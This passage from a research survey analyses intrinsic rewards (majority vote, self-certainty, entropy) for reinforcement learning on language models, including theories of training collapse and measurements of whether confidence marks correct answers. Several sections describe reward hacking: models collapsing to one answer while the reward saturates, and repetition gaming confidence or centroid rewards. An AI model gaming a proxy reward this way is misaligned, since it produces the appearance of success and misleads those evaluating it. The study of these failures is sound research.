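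Ordinary training differs from this test in two important ways. The first is the number of responses. He and colleagues normally used eight, which they say gives reasonable stability. But an answer that makes up 7% of responses would be missing from 56% of groups of eight, and one that makes up 15% would be missing from 27%, so the vote on such problems would often go to a different answer.

Ordinary training also differs in that it covers many problems at once. An update on one problem changes parameters that the model uses for the others, so the majority answer to a problem can change even with perfect votes. Zuo and colleagues used this to explain how TTRL becomes more accurate than its first votes. In the long SRT runs, where the model ended up answering 1 to everything, the majority must have changed on many problems.

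If the majority answer to each problem never changed, accuracy on the training problems would end at the starting majority accuracy. A model that begins with an average accuracy of 30% and a majority accuracy of 50% would rise to 50% and stay there. So the theorem can account for the early rise, but not for improvement beyond that level or a later fall to almost zero. He and colleagues attribute collapse to confidence that doesn't match correctness. On a single problem, that mismatch turns an occasional right answer into a consistent wrong one, but it can't by itself make a model start failing problems that the majority originally got right.

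Another of their experiments shows the same gap. They took one vote on each of 1,024 problems and ran 1,024 updates on the resulting rewards without voting again. The majority reward reached 1, as the exact solution predicts, but accuracy on AIME and AMC fell to zero. The solution analyzes one problem at a time, so it can't predict damage to other problems.

He and colleagues also sketch an extension of the theorem to other rewards. It relies on the more probable of two responses always earning the higher reward. That is true of RLSC, whose reward is the probability itself. It isn't true in general of the others:

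- Average log-probability can favour a long, improbable response over a short, probable one.
- Token entropy gives "408" and "398" the same score when they come from the same distribution.
- A majority reward gives 0 to the single most probable response if that response ends in a minority answer.

He and colleagues exclude self-certainty from the argument because a very improbable response can also score highly on it. They present the extension as a sketch and support it with training curves.

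### Collapse through shared parameters

In October 2026, Ding proposed an explanation of collapse based on how problems influence one another. As Ding describes them, Huang's and He's analyses cover a single problem or an average over problems. Neither explains the finding that training is stable on a few dozen problems but not on many hundreds.

Ding's model has *N* problems with two possible answers each, plus and minus. For each problem, *z* is the logarithm of the odds of plus, so *z* = 0 means a probability of 0.5 and *z* = 0.5 means 0.62. This number has two parts:

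$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

Each problem has its own parameter *u*, and all problems share *v*. In a language model, *v* could be a preference for a particular number, a particular format or short answers. The constant λ sets how strongly *v* affects each problem.

Suppose the model votes with three responses per problem. The average change in *z* from one update is proportional to

$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

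where *p* is the probability of plus. The factor 2*p* − 1 pushes the model towards whichever answer is ahead, and *p*(1 − *p*) makes the push fade as the model becomes certain. The push is strongest at *z* = 1.32, or *p* = 0.79, where *F* reaches its maximum of 0.096. Ding writes this maximum as *F*\*.

Now suppose half of the problems lean towards plus, with *z* = 0.5, and the other half lean towards minus, with *z* = −0.5. Their pushes on *v* cancel. If a chance change in *v* raises every *z* by 0.1, the two halves move to 0.6 and −0.4. The plus half then pushes up with a strength of 0.067 and the minus half pushes down with a strength of 0.047, so *v* moves further in the same direction.

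If the problems had started at 2 and −2, the same shift would have moved them to 2.1 and −1.9, with pushes of 0.076 up and 0.084 down. The net downward push would have partly cancelled the shift. A shared bias therefore grows while the model is uncertain, with *p* between 0.21 and 0.79, and shrinks once it is confident.

Whether the bias grows enough to change any answers depends on a race. Each problem's own parameter learns only when training reaches that problem, so with more problems it takes longer to become confident. The shared parameter learns from every problem, and its growth rate doesn't depend on *N*. A larger training set gives the bias more time to grow. If the bias starts at size δ and the problems start with a lean of *a*, it becomes large enough to flip answers at roughly

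$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\big[F^*/F(a)\big]}$$

With δ = 0.01, λ = 0.2 and *a* = 0.5, the numerator is 4.61 and the denominator is 0.04 × 0.514, which gives about 224 problems. Halving λ would raise the threshold to about 900. The formula is approximate, and solving the underlying equations without sampling noise gives about 175.

Below the threshold, the answers to each problem settle on that problem's first majority, as in He's theorem. Above it, the answers to all the problems drift to the same one, so the majorities change. In Ding's simulations, 80% of the first majorities were right, but runs that collapsed ended with an accuracy of 50%, which is chance level, and a majority reward of 0.999. With λ = 0.1 and *a* = 0.5, half of the runs collapsed at about 536 problems. Tripling or quadrupling the number of problems was enough to raise the share of runs that collapsed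 from none to all.

In the simulations, models that started outside the uncertain range never collapsed, even with ten times as much training. This fits the tendency of models that start out less certain to fail sooner. Making batches 16 times larger only about doubled the threshold.

Larger voting groups made Ding's simulated model more resistant to collapse. With GRPO, the number of problems needed to cause a collapse rose from about 550 with three responses per problem to about 1,560 with 16. He et al. had found that models collapsed sooner with more responses per problem. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because Ding measured how many problems cause a collapse and He et al. measured how soon it happens. Still, the theory doesn't obviously predict what happened in the larger models.

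### The test on a small Transformer

In a real network, problems also influence each other in a helpful way. Learning to answer one problem more confidently can make the network more confident in its own answers to others, whatever those answers are. Ding includes this by measuring how an update on one problem moves the rest. Let *k*ᵤ be the average push towards a common answer, *k*ₛ the average push towards each problem's own current answer, and *k* the effect on the problem itself that remains after subtracting both. The logarithm of the total growth of the shared bias is then

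$$\Lambda(N) = \ln\!\Big[\frac{F^*}{F(a)}\Big]\cdot\frac{N k_u}{k + N k_s}$$

In the simulations, collapse began at a Λ of about 2.6. If *k*ₛ is large enough, Λ levels off below that value as *N* grows, so collapse should not occur however many problems there are.

Ding tested the theory on the tiny Transformer that compares the sums of two groups of three digits. Swapping the two groups always reverses the correct answer. Ding built a version of the network that processes both orders and subtracts one output from the other, so a bias towards one answer on every input cancels out. This version did not collapse in any of 168 runs. When Ding added a strong shared bias back, the network collapsed in 335 of 336 runs. This is good evidence that a shared direction causes the collapse in this network.

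Predicting *which* networks would collapse worked less well. Ding measured each network before reinforcement learning and used the measurements to simulate its training. For 154 combinations of network and training-set size, the simulation predicted whether more than half of the runs would collapse. It was right for 71% of them, while always predicting collapse would have been right for 73%. It also underestimated the risk, which it put at 46% on average, when 71% of the runs collapsed. The predictions were more useful for ranking runs. When a run that collapsed was paired with one that didn't, the collapsed run had the higher predicted risk in 87% of pairs.

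For one ordinary network, the measurements imply that Λ can't exceed 0.34, no matter how many problems there are, yet the network collapsed in 29 of 42 runs. Part of the error is because training changes the influences that Ding measured at the start. In one network, the protective influence fell from 0.42 to 0.07 times the problem-specific effect during the first pass through the data. The influences changed much less in the ordinary networks, so their unexpected collapses need another explanation.

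One remedy Ding tried was a bonus for using both answers equally often. Given enough weight, the bonus stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy stayed near chance because the network settled on an arbitrary rule that split the inputs evenly. This suggests that the network could drift in more than one shared direction and that the bonus blocked only one of them.

Nobody has yet measured λ or δ in a pretrained language model. The example threshold of 224 problems falls between the 128 that He and colleagues found safe and the 512 that they didn't, but a different λ could have put it outside that range. Ding's theory also covers only majority rewards. It would extend to the failures of certainty rewards if a preference for short or repetitive text were also a shared direction, but Ding didn't test this.

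### What still separates the rewards

The exact solution for one update also shows how the rewards differ. Before the update, the four possible one-token answers to 17 × 24 have probability 0.7 for "408" and 0.1 for each of the others. The table gives the probability of "408" after one full update with β = 1.

| Reward | Reward for "408" | Reward for each other answer | New probability of "408" |
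|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | −0.94 | −0.94 | 0.70 |
| Self-certainty | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Probability (RLSC) or meaning share (EMPO) | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.81 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Log-probability | −0.36 | −2.30 | 0.94 |

GRPO's rescaling would remove most of these differences. If "408" won the majority vote, the probability, majority-vote and log-probability rewards would all give the same update here. Token entropy and self-certainty would still give no update.

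The rewards also lead to different end points. Under the convergence theorem, a majority reward removes every answer but one and keeps the relative probabilities of the solutions that reach it. For example, if "408" is the remaining answer and only two solutions reach it, starting probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.67 and 0.33. RLSC reaches its maximum only when the model always writes exactly the same text. Low token entropy also means that the model's choice of each token varies little, but any sufficiently predictable text meets this condition, including one that the model rarely wrote before training.

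## Does token-level confidence mark correct answers and sound reasoning?

Researchers who use intrinsic rewards assume that a model is more confident when it is right. They often support this assumption by showing that confidence and accuracy are correlated across a benchmark, but the correlation can arise because a model is more confident on easy questions. GRPO compares responses to the same question, so these rewards work only if the correct responses have higher confidence than the incorrect ones.

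### Easy questions and correct responses

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two questions and ten responses to each. Nine responses to the first question are correct, and all ten have a confidence score of 1. Only one response to the second question is correct, and all ten score 0.

*AUROC*, a standard measure of separation, is the chance that a random correct response scores higher than a random incorrect one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for an uninformative score. With all 20 responses pooled, the AUROC is 0.9. For each question separately, it is 0.5 because all ten responses have the same score. The score can be used to identify the easier question, but not to choose between two responses to the same question.

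Zhou and colleagues therefore use two measures. *Within-question discrimination* is the AUROC for a single question, averaged over all questions that have both correct and incorrect responses. *Cross-question discrimination* compares whole questions. If $\bar S_q$ is the average score of the responses to question *q* and $\hat r_q$ is the share that are correct, it is

$$\Pr\big(\bar S_q > \bar S_{q'} \,\big|\, \hat r_q > \hat r_{q'}\big) + \tfrac12\Pr\big(\bar S_q = \bar S_{q'} \,\big|\, \hat r_q > \hat r_{q'}\big)$$

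In other words, it is the chance that the model is more confident on the question it gets right more often.

How well a confidence-based method performs is a poor substitute for these measurements. Suppose four of five responses give the same wrong answer with a score of 1 each, and the fifth gives the right answer with a score of 2. The score ranks the correct response above all the others, but a vote weighted by confidence picks the wrong answer by 4 to 2.

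### Five models and four measures

Zhou and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models, two of Google's Gemma 4 models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The questions came from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. They collected 512 responses from each model to each question, for a total of 660,480.

They averaged four measures over each response: token entropy, self-certainty, the log-probability of the most probable token, and the *logit gap*, the difference in log-probability between the most probable token and the 20th. They calculated entropy and self-certainty from the top 20 tokens rather than the full vocabulary. The table gives averages over the three benchmarks.

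| Model | Self-certainty, within | Self-certainty, across | Entropy, within | Entropy, across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.63 |

For every model, every measure discriminated better across questions than within them. The logit gap gave almost the same results as self-certainty, and the top token's log-probability gave almost the same results as entropy. For GPT-OSS-20B, within-question discrimination was between 0.51 and 0.53 on every measure, barely above chance.

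Self-certainty does better than entropy on the Qwen models, even though both are computed from the same probabilities. This is probably because self-certainty is also sensitive to the probabilities of unlikely tokens, which still vary when one token has nearly all the probability and entropy is close to zero.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because averaging over many responses to a question removes noise that remains in the score of a single response. Zhou and colleagues checked this by comparing single responses throughout. The correct response had a larger logit gap than the incorrect one 80% of the time when the two came from different questions, and 58% of the time when they answered the same question. Pairs from different questions made up 99% of all pairs, so the pooled AUROC was also 0.80 and barely reflected the weaker result within questions.

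Some of the advantage across questions comes from questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. Without those questions, cross-question discrimination for self-certainty fell from 0.73 to 0.66, no longer clearly above the within-question figure of 0.61. For entropy, discrimination was still clearly higher across questions (0.61) than within them (0.53).

### What GRPO can use

Zhou and colleagues mention training on self-certainty as one use that depends on within-question discrimination, but they didn't train any models, so the consequences for training are an inference from their measurements.

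When confidence is the reward, GRPO subtracts the mean confidence of the answers sampled for each question. This removes whatever information confidence contains about the question's difficulty, which is the stronger part of the signal. GRPO therefore trains on the weaker part, the differences in confidence among answers to the same question.

Token-level confidence is a weak signal of correctness. In a group of one right and one wrong response, GRPO's rescaling gives the higher-scoring response an advantage of +1 and the other −1. With an answer key, the right response always gets the +1. If a certainty reward scores the right response higher with probability 0.61, that response's average advantage is 0.61 − 0.39 = 0.22. With entropy's average of 0.53, the average advantage is 0.06.

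Even an average push of 0.06 can add up over many updates and raise accuracy. But the same updates reinforce everything else that makes a response score highly, and when the signal is weak, these side effects make up more of each update.

The problem is worse when a model's responses to a question are all right or all wrong, as they were for 425 of the 1,290 combinations of model and question. GRPO would learn nothing from these cases with an answer key, but with self-certainty it would still reward some responses and penalize others for reasons unrelated to correctness.

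The cross-question signal could still help in choosing which problems to train on, since that choice happens before GRPO compares responses.

These figures come from finished reasoning models, whereas many experiments with intrinsic rewards start from base models. Base models write more broken or rambling responses, which may be easier to detect from confidence. Confidence can also become less useful for telling good responses from bad ones during training, as Jin and colleagues found on code.

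### Digits, symbols and the ends of words

Correctness explains little of the variation in confidence, but Zhou and colleagues found large differences in confidence between types of token, shown here as averages over all models and benchmarks.

| Token type | Self-certainty | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 11.7 | 0.54 |
| Punctuation and formatting | 15.3 | 0.24 |
| Mathematical symbols | 16.4 | 0.16 |
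| Digits | 19.5 | 0.05 |

Given these averages, changing a tenth of a response's tokens from words to digits would raise its self-certainty by 0.78, whether or not the digits were correct.

Self-certainty also varies with a token's position within a word. In two-token words, it averaged 12.2 on the first token and 18.2 on the second. The first token largely determines which word the model is writing, so the second only completes the spelling. A response with many long or unusual words therefore gets a higher average for reasons unrelated to its argument.

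Removing these effects improved average within-question AUROC only slightly. Leaving out the later pieces of words and numbers raised it by at most 0.003, and leaving out digits and unclassified tokens raised it by at most 0.008. Giving the four token types equal weight worked slightly better, raising the logit gap's AUROC by about 0.01 to 0.02 on four models but lowering it on the fifth. The mix of tokens adds noise, but removing it doesn't reveal a strong signal of correctness.

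### Difficulty shows early and correctness late

Among responses to the same question, confidence is more informative at the end of a response than at the start. The logit gap over the first 1,000 tokens had a cross-question discrimination of 0.72, almost as good as the 0.74 from complete responses, but its within-question discrimination was 0.50, which is chance. Within questions, the last 1,000 tokens gave 0.63, slightly better than the complete response, and the last 5% of each response gave 0.65.

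Most of this late signal doesn't come from the answer itself. When Zhou and colleagues removed the final answer from the last 1,000 tokens, discrimination stayed at 0.63. The last 1,000 tokens did not always discriminate better than the complete response. For Gemma 4-26B, for example, they scored 0.53, against 0.57 for the complete response.

In the RENT experiments, Prabhudesai and colleagues found that the entropy of the final-answer tokens correlated only weakly with accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found that scoring only those tokens was the best way to separate correct from incorrect answers to the same question on four of their five models, but did worse across questions. This difference may explain the weak RENT correlation. If that correlation mixed responses to different questions, it mostly measured question difficulty, which the answer tokens predict poorly.

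Zhou and colleagues built a sampling method on the distinction. It draws up to 256 responses to a question, stopping once 32 have a high enough logit gap over their first 1,000 tokens. It then takes a vote, giving more weight to responses that were more confident over their last 500 tokens. The method reached 79.5% accuracy with 18% of the tokens used by an ordinary vote over 256 responses, which reached 78.7%. Filtering by the early scores produced the saving, and weighting by the late scores produced the extra accuracy. The median question needed only 32 responses, so much of the saving may be possible because the other 224 votes add little.

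### The course of uncertainty over a response

An average also discards the order in which a model was sure and unsure. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, tracked uncertainty over time. At each token they computed three quantities: entropy, the variance *p*(1 − *p*) of the chosen token, and an estimate of how much the token's probability would change if the model's parameters were slightly different. They did this for both the next token and the final answer, which gave six series per response. They summarized each series by its early, middle and late averages, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line.

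A simple classifier then learned to predict from these 30 numbers whether the final answer was correct. The five models had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.81 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.78 for Llama-3.1-8B, while self-certainty reached 0.69 and 0.49. For Qwen3-0.6B, the classifier did no better than self-certainty. Its results on ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems, ranged from 0.52 to 0.80.

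These scores don't show that the way uncertainty changes during a response can be used to distinguish right from wrong responses to the same question. Grünefeld and colleagues used greedy decoding, which gives one response per question, so every comparison was between different questions. They present an AUROC of 0.80 from the first 300 tokens as a sign that errors can be detected early. Given the findings of Zhou and colleagues, the classifier may instead have detected which questions were hard. It also learned from labelled answers, so it would not be a label-free reward.

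In almost all cases, uncertainty about the next token and about the final answer fell more over the course of correct responses than incorrect ones. (The paper's abstract and detailed results agree on this, but its discussion states the opposite.) However, the uncertainty estimate based on small parameter changes was lower for wrong final answers than for right ones, so rewarding low values of it would favour wrong answers. Grünefeld and colleagues interpret this difference as the wrong answers being closer to the training data.

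Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Centroids as Intrinsic Rewards for Test-Time Scaling*, used timing to choose among responses to the same question, which is closer to what GRPO needs. They noticed that uncertain tokens come in clusters. In their method, a high-entropy phase begins at a token whose entropy is in the top 1% for that response and ends after two consecutive tokens in the bottom 80%. If phase *n* has *m*ₙ tokens and its midpoint is at position *p*ₙ in a response of *L* tokens, the *entropy centroid* is

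$$C = \frac{\sum_n m_n\,p_n}{L\,\sum_n m_n}$$

If a 1,000-token response has a 20-token phase centred on position 110 and a 10-token phase centred on position 705, its centroid is (20 × 110 + 10 × 705) / (1,000 × 30) = 0.31, so most of its uncertainty came early. In one example with 64 responses to a single question, the median centroid was about 0.47 for correct responses and 0.55 for incorrect ones. Because the thresholds are relative to each response, the centroid measures only when the model was uncertain. A response with high uncertainty throughout can therefore have the same centroid as one with low uncertainty.

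Picking the response with the lowest centroid beat average accuracy in all 30 combinations of five models and six benchmarks, by 5.3 points on average. Picking the response with the highest self-certainty gained only 0.2 points on average in the same tests. On the 15 combinations where voting was possible, picking by centroid gained 6.7 points and majority voting gained 6.6. Some individual gains rest on very few problems. The largest, 14.8 points, amounts to between four and five of the 30 problems in AIME 2025.

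Zhao, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the centroid as a training reward but haven't tested it. Under the formula, a model could exploit this reward by repeating itself. If the response above repeated itself for another 1,000 tokens and its uncertain phases stayed the same, *L* would double and the centroid would fall from 0.31 to 0.15. Their selection method already discards responses with unusual centroids to guard against repetition and other failures, and this filter changed accuracy on AIME by 3 to 7 points.

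### Looking for the weakest passage

Averaging confidence over a long response can hide one bad passage. To address this, *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepConf, which computes self-certainty from the most probable tokens and averages it over overlapping windows of up to 2,048 tokens. It then scores a response by its least confident window, by the average of the least confident tenth of its windows, or by its last 2,048 tokens. For example, if one response has nine windows with a confidence of 16 and one with 8, and another has ten windows at 14, the first has the higher average (15.2 against 14), but the second scores much higher by its least confident window (14 against 8).

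Fu and colleagues report that these local scores separate correct from incorrect responses better than the average does. Their plots appear to combine responses to 30 competition problems, so part of that separation may again reflect differences in problem difficulty. Voting compares responses to one problem at a time, so it is a better test. Fu and colleagues sampled 512 responses per problem, kept the 10% with the most confident endings, and took a weighted vote among them.

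The gain depended mostly on the model. For an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, accuracy was 5.5 points higher on average than with an ordinary vote over all 512 responses, and its accuracy on Harvard–MIT tournament problems rose from 69.6% to 83.9%. For Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, the average gains were 0.4 and 0.6 points. GPT-OSS-120B rose from 97.0% to 99.9% on AIME 2025, a gain of less than one problem out of 30. Its score on the Harvard–MIT problems fell from 92.9% to 88.9%. Weighting all 512 votes by average confidence never changed accuracy by more than 0.4 points.

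DeepConf can also stop a response partway through. It first generates 16 complete responses to set a confidence threshold, then stops any later response when the confidence of its current window falls below that threshold. On AIME 2025, this reduced the number of generated tokens by up to 84.7%.

Local confidence can be a very poor guide to which attempt is correct outside mathematics. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues tested it on τ²-bench, where a model acts as a customer-service agent and must use tools and follow company rules. MiniMax-M2.5 completed 66.1% of the tasks on average. Picking the attempt with the most confident ending lowered this to 32.0%, while picking the one with the lowest entropy centroid raised it to 73.0%.

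Using the weakest window as a training reward might also discourage a model from checking its work. Fu and colleagues found that confidence drops around words like "wait" and "however", and they see these drops as a cause of later errors. But the same words appear when a model stops to check its work, so the reward could penalize them there too.

### Right answers with poor reasoning

Every test so far counts a response as good if its final answer is right. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model's most confident responses also contain sound reasoning.

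They sampled 16 responses per problem from nine open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using six benchmarks in mathematics, science and common sense. Their confidence score is the average probability of the least probable tenth of the tokens in a response. For each model and benchmark, they ranked all the responses together by this score and kept the top 10%. GPT-4o-mini then graded a sample of these from 1 to 5 on four qualities: internal consistency, logical flow, usefulness of the steps, and factual accuracy. The *Filtered Reasoning Score* (FRS) is the average grade, rescaled to 0–100.

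In a separate test, Pathak and colleagues compared the grade of the most confident response to a question with that of a random other response to the same question. The table shows the average grade among the most confident half of responses, the FRS, and the result of this test, all averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Top 50% | Top 10% (FRS) | Most confident minus random |
|---|---|---|---|
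| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 85.7 | 88.5 | +5.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 72.2 | 79.9 | +7.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0 | 76.3 | +3.5 |
| Phi-4 | 73.4 | 74.2 | +2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 76.9 | 73.8 | −3.5 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 81.5 | 69.7 | −13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 67.5 | 68.1 | −9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 58.7 | 63.1 | −3.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 40.1 | 26.3 | −12.3 |

For five of the nine models, the most confident response to a question had worse reasoning than a random one. The five include Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which many of the experiments with intrinsic rewards used. Llama's grades rise as the confidence filter tightens, even though its most confident response to a question is slightly worse than average. The filter ranks responses to different questions together, so it can improve the grades just by selecting questions that the model handles well. The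 second test is needed to rule this out, because it compares responses to the same question.

Models with similar accuracy can differ in the quality of their reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Qwen2.5-Math-7B both solved 63.6% of MATH500, but DeepSeek's FRS was 94.0 and Qwen's was 77.5. Among the most confident tenth of responses, Phi-4-Reasoning was right slightly more often than the DeepSeek model (79.3% against 77.1%), but its reasoning scored 19 points lower.

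In Phi-4-Reasoning's case, the cause was repetition, which also occurs in training on certainty rewards, though no such reward had encouraged it here. The model was asked how many pages a day someone must read to finish a 249-page book in three days. It correctly computed 249 / 3 = 83, then repeated its final answer for about 8,600 characters. The repetition was so predictable that the response ranked in the 96th percentile for confidence, while its grades of 2, 1, 1 and 5 amount to 31 out of 100. Pathak and colleagues point out that training on confidence would push a model to exploit the link between repetition and confidence, whereas an evaluation does not.

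They also observe that confidence selected better reasoning in models that had gone through reinforcement learning, and treat this as suggestive. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the two DeepSeek models only learned to imitate a model trained that way.

### What the grader can miss

These results depend on how well GPT-4o-mini judges reasoning. Pathak and colleagues had ten people grade 500 responses with the same instructions. GPT-4o-mini's grades were within one point of the human ones 78% of the time, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Being within one point is a loose standard on a five-point scale, since a grader that always gave 3 would meet it for every response that people graded 2, 3 or 4. Only one person graded each response, so we don't know how well people agree with one another.

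The grader also saw the correct answer, so it may have given higher grades to reasoning that reached the right result. In that case, the grades partly measure correctness again. Three of the four qualities (consistency, flow and usefulness) had correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with one another, so the rubric measures about two things rather than four.

The scores may give too much weight to tidy writing. One problem was to add 11 to the greatest common factor of 6,432 and 132. The response first gave the factor as 4, then corrected it to 12 by factoring both numbers, confirmed this by another method, and correctly answered 23. It received 2 on every quality, or 25 out of 100, for contradicting and repeating itself. A reader who cares about reliable reasoning might give it some credit for catching the error.

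A text grader also can't tell whether the written steps produced the answer. The rubric defines its "faithfulness" category as internal consistency, so a model could reach an answer some other way, write a consistent derivation to match, and get full marks.

Pathak and colleagues also scored responses to the mathematics questions with a *process reward model*, a network trained to judge each step of a solution. Over all responses, its ranking of the nine models had a correlation of only 0.15 with the FRS ranking, too weak to distinguish from chance. The process reward model ranked Phi-4-Reasoning first because each repeated line was valid as a step, while the FRS ranked it eighth on the same benchmarks. For the most confident responses alone, the correlation between the two rankings rose to 0.78.

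## Does agreement mark correct answers?

Agreement rewards depend on the assumption that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones do. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* presents this as a hypothesis.

If a problem has only one correct answer, right answers coincide by definition, so the assumption is really about the errors. Suppose a model is right with probability *p*, and its most common mistake makes up a share *q* of its wrong answers. That mistake has probability (1 − *p*)*q*, so a vote over many responses picks the right answer if

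$$p > (1-p)\,q \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p > \frac{q}{1+q}$$

If the most common mistake makes up a tenth of the errors, the right answer is the most common answer when its probability is above about 9%. That threshold rises to a third if the mistake makes up half of the errors, and to 50% if every error is the same.

### The same model with and without reasoning

Reasoning models usually differ from other models in their training data and often in size, so comparing the two doesn't show how reasoning affects the spread of errors. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. A prompt setting switches lengthy reasoning before the answer on or off in these models without changing their parameters. Each model answered each of 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times in each mode.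 With four further models from the OLMo and Gemma families, the experiment produced 74,944 responses.

Althoubi's *collision index* is the chance that two randomly chosen wrong responses to a problem give the same answer. If *n* responses are wrong and *n*ₐ of them give the wrong answer *a*, the index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose the right answer is 15 and eight responses give 12, 12, 12, 15, 15, 9, 7 and 20. Six are wrong, which makes 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs of wrong responses. The two answers match in 3 × 2 = 6 of these pairs, so the index is 6/30, or 0.2. If the 9 and the 7 had also been 12, the index would be 20/30, or 0.67. The table gives the average over all problems with at least two wrong responses.

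| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched one another more often when reasoning was on. If reasoning made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,024. The comparisons aren't fully independent, though, because both models answered the same questions. Only six of the ten differences are clearly above zero individually.

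Part of the increase could come from the choice of problems. Qwen3-8B gave two or more wrong responses to only 25 MATH-500 problems with reasoning on, compared with 117 with reasoning off, and those 25 might be the ones with the most tempting wrong answers. Althoubi repeated the analysis using only problems with at least two wrong responses in each mode. The index was still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, and the median difference fell only from 0.13 to 0.12.

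A likely explanation is that reasoning catches careless slips, which lead to different wrong answers, but not misunderstandings, which lead to the same wrong answer each time. Althoubi didn't test this.

### More concentrated errors, but fewer of them

Concentrated errors affect the result of a vote only when the model is often wrong. Althoubi calls the share of problems with fewer than half of the usable responses correct the *danger zone*. Averaged over the ten comparisons, it was 36.9% with reasoning off and 13.6% with reasoning on. The drop was largest in competition mathematics. For Qwen3-8B, the danger zone fell from 79.8% to 17.0% on AIME, but only from 47.0% to 33.9% on GPQA-Diamond. It overstates how many problems depend on the spread of errors, because it includes problems with no correct responses, where a vote can't select the right answer.

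The two effects roughly cancel. On MATH-500, voting over eight responses instead of taking one raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 5.0 of a possible 15.6 points with reasoning off, and by 1.6 of a possible 5.2 points with reasoning on. Voting therefore captured about a third of the possible gain in each case, and the result for the 32B model was similar.

Concentration may make the vote less accurate on problems where some responses are right, but fewer than half. For the 8B model, the vote picked the right answer to 13.0% of these problems with reasoning off and 6.7% with it on. For the 32B model, the figures were 20.1% and 14.9%. These drops are in the expected direction, but there were few such problems with reasoning on, and the difference across all models could be due to chance.

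### Weighted votes and answer entropy

Althoubi tested whether voting improves when confident responses get more weight, which might help when wrong answers coincide. The test used six confidence signals, plus a learned combination of all six, on eight models (counting each Qwen3 mode separately) and five benchmarks. In none of the 280 comparisons did weighting significantly beat plain voting after correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, five passed the 5% threshold, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

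The weighted and plain votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases, so weighting may help a little, but the votes differed too rarely for these tests to detect a benefit. The result doesn't rule out a benefit from discarding unconfident responses altogether, which is how Fu and colleagues got their larger gains with DeepConf.

Entropy over the eight final answers predicted correctness much more consistently than entropy over the tokens of the answer. Answer entropy had an average AUROC between 0.83 and 0.88 for every model, while the AUROC of token entropy ranged from 0.39 on MATH-500 to 0.80 on AIME for a single OLMo model. Answer entropy can help choose training problems, as in EMPO's filter, but it can't rank responses to the same problem because all eight share the same value.

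The log-probability of the answer was even less dependable. In the learned combination for Qwen3-8B, its weight was +0.13 with reasoning off and −0.18 with reasoning on. For the 32B model, both weights were negative. Althoubi concludes that high confidence in the answer predicts an error when the 8B model reasons. The weights alone don't establish this, because each one measures what the log-probability adds once the other five signals are known. A signal that predicts correctness on its own can still get a negative weight if it overlaps with the others.

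Multiple-choice questions limit how well any of these signals can do, because a lucky guess looks the same as an unlucky one. Suppose a model knows some answers and guesses the rest at random. With accuracy *a* and a chance rate *c*, it knows a fraction *K* = (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*) of the answers, and the highest possible AUROC is

$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}$$

The smaller Gemma model was right on 38.6% of GPQA-Diamond questions, where chance is 25%. By this calculation, it could answer 18% of the questions without guessing, and more than half of its correct answers were guesses. Agreement's score of 0.605 is less poor than it looks, because the ceiling was 0.735.

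### Agreement on the wrong option

Kaihua Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) analysed 265,000 responses from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to questions from GPQA-Diamond and AIME. Members of a graduate course collected the responses, sampling 50 each time they asked a model a question. The share of responses that gave the majority answer was only a weak guide to whether that answer was right, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59.

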